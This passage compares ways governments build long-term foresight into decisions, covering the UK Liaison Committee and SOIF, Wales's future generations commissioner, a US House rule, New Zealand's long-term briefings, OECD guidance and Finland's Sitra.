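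The campaign for a UK committee continues. SOIF's *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* (2026) says the Liaison Committee found that short-term government had "destroyed public confidence in our democracy". The committee's own announcement is milder, warning that neglect of long-term problems is undermining young people's trust. One of the inquiry's two specialist advisers also wrote SOIF's *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, so the two bodies aren't independent and their agreement about the remedy is weaker evidence than it seems.

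Wales has gone further with a 2015 act that requires public bodies to work towards seven national goals and show how they have considered the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can examine how an organisation works and demand a public explanation from a minister, but can't block a decision. Howe thought these examinations reached habits that a parliamentary committee would miss, such as whether staff have any time for foresight. A commissioner could, for example, ask a health board how many of its staff could still do their jobs if its AI failed. Howe admitted that a law can't determine whether an organisation changes its culture or merely pays "lip service".

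An American rule suggests that her caution is justified. Since 1974, nearly all standing committees of the House of Representatives have been required to study the future of the subjects they cover. Some of SOIF's interviewees said very few do, because nobody holds them to account.

New Zealand's version may do better because it names the people responsible. Since 2020, the head of every government department has had to publish a briefing on long-term risks and opportunities every three years. Readers could at least compare successive briefings to check whether a department had noticed a slow change and what it had done about it three years later.

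The OECD's recent guidance concentrates on how to practise foresight. *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* (Tõnurist and Orlik, 2025) lists conditions that help, including support from leaders, skilled staff and suitable procedures, and provides questions for organisations to assess themselves. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* adds 25 possible disruptions for stress-testing policies and drawing up action plans. This advice is sensible and similar to SOIF's. But a department could meet every condition and still make the same decisions as before, so a good self-assessment is at most evidence that the department uses foresight.

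American proposals rely more on the president. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Linking foresight to decision making* recommends a central hub and the president's backing for using foresight in policy and budgets. Scoblic proposes an advisory board that reports to the president's office, and thinks the president's support matters more than how the board is organised.

The discontinuation of Global Trends supports his view of what matters, but it also shows a weakness in his remedy, because a board that depends on the president's support can lose it after an election. Simon Case told the Liaison Committee that he and the government's chief scientific adviser had recently revived a group in which the heads of departments discuss subjects such as ageing and AI.

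Separate funding gives foresight bodies some protection. Finland's Sitra, a public fund that studies the future, has its own money and answers to parliament instead of the government. SOIF considers such funds more secure than a line in the annual budget, though politicians can still cut them. Their distance from government is a drawback, because influence seems to come from working closely with decision-makers. Finland also has a foresight process in the prime minister's office. Slow change probably needs this combination more than emergencies do, because one body has to keep measuring the change after ministers lose interest, while another has to be close enough to advise ministers on decisions.
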